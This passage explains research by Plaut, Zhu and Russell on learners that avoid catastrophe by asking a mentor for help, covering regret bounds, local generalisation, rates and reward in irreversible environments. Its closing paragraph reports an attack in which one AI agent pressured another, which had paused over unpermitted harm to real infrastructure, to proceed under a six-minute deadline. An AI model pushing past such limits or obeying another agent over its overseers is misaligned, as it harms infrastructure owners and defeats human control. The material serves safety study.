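Another solution is to let the learner ask for help before it acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can consult a mentor, such as a human supervisor. In each round, the learner sees an input and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout is therefore the product of the payoffs, and regret is

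Regret = (μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T for the mentor) − (μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T for the learner).

When payoffs are summed, the usual goal is for average regret per round to tend to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. That would be too weak here. Over 10,000 rounds, a regret of √T is 100, or an average of 0.01 per round. If the learner adds a 1% risk of catastrophe in every round, its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The goal is therefore for total regret to tend to zero as T grows.

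The learner is given the planned length T at the start and sets its level of caution accordingly. With a longer planned deployment, it asks more questions in total and takes less risk overall, but the accumulated risk does not fall as a given deployment continues.

### What the learner needs from a mentor

The learner in this model never observes the payoffs, because people normally see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. Everything it learns comes from the mentor. The guarantee depends on three main assumptions:

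- The mentor follows a fixed policy and answers whenever the learner asks. The policy need not be the best possible, but the learner's regret is measured against it.
- An action the mentor would take in a similar situation is almost as safe in the current one. If two situations are a distance r apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other adds a risk of at most Lr, where L is a constant. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation.
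- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an online learner can learn. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or else a finite VC dimension with smoothed inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every combination of two answers. For thresholds it is 1, although their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

The 2024 paper proves that, without the third assumption, any learner whose share of questions to the mentor tends to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In the proof, each input is a random number between 0 and 1. The adversary divides this range into many sections and chooses the safe action in each one independently, so the learner can't use an answer about one section to infer the safe action in another.

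Suppose a learner asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds, with 10,000 sections and L = 1. Each wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of only 0.0025%. But the learner asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there, so it takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at best about 1 in 77,000.

### How the risk can tend to zero

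Under all three assumptions, the learner runs Hedge on a finite set of policies that approximates the mentor's class, and updates the weights only when it has randomly chosen to ask the mentor. This limits how often it disagrees with the mentor. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier case in which the mentor took the action the learner is about to take. This limits how dangerous each disagreement can be.

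The 2025 version limits both the number of disagreements with the mentor and the risk each one adds. Suppose one number describes each situation, with L = 1 and T = 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The learner asks roughly 1,000 random questions and disagrees with the mentor about 10 times. It also asks whenever the nearest relevant case is more than 0.01 away, so each disagreement adds a risk of at most 1%, for a total of about 10%. With 100 million rounds, the learner disagrees about 100 times, but each disagreement adds at most 0.01%, so the total falls to about 1%.

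If n numbers describe each situation, the total added risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors, and the number of requests for help grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The share of rounds in which the learner asks for help therefore shrinks at the same rate as the risk. With the 2024 algorithm, the risk shrinks slightly faster, as T^(−1/(2n+1)), but the number of requests also grows faster, as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table uses the 2025 rates with all constants set to 1.

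| Numbers describing each situation (n) | Added risk and share of questions at T = 10,000 | Decisions before both fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 22% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 66% | 10⁴⁴ |

The learner asks so many questions because it needs a nearby example for almost every situation it might meet, and the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with n. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of the mentor's decisions could let the learner ask considerably fewer questions.

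### Reward in an irreversible environment

Avoiding catastrophe is easier if the learner has nothing else to achieve. The 2025 paper therefore also considers reward, in environments where an action can permanently change which situations are reachable and nobody resets the learner. It uses policy regret, the difference between what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point and what the learner earned. If each step in Heaven earns a reward of 1 and each step in Hell earns 0, a learner that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven has a regret of T − 1.

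The paper proves that regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on total added risk. One irreversible mistake can lose all later reward, up to about T. The expected loss therefore stays small relative to T only if the total probability of such a mistake tends to zero. With the rates above, the regret bound grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 1 and 10,000 steps, that is about 1,000, or 10% of the largest possible reward.

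This result holds even when a single decision can destroy almost everything, a case that Christiano's low-stakes assumption excludes. It also doesn't require convexity. But Hedge may have to track an enormous number of policies, and Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

Local generalisation is also a demanding assumption. Suppose each situation in the attack that needs 100 conditions is described by the share of conditions that already hold. At 98%, the mentor can safely approve a change that creates another condition, but at 99% the same approval causes a catastrophe. The risk jumps from 0 to 1 between situations only 0.01 apart, so L must be at least 100. With n = 1, the bound on added risk then falls below 100% only after more than 100 million decisions. A better description would place the two situations far apart, but the company would need some way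 of recognising that the last condition is different.

The learner does not need to know this description, but it must be able to measure exactly how far a new situation is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains an open problem. They also prove in the 2024 paper that the guarantee is impossible without some assumption like local generalisation, even with smoothed inputs and a finite VC dimension.

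The mentor, too, must be safe and available before the learner acts. The 2024 paper argues that if a high-stakes application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application. For the code-review assistant, the mentor could be a panel of senior engineers. The guarantee would let the assistant match the panel's safety, but asking the engineers would not help if they also missed a dangerous change.

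During the Hugging Face attack, one agent recognised that its task did not permit unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused. According to OpenAI, another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. A rule requiring agents to ask for help would have to specify who can answer and prevent the agents from acting until that person does.
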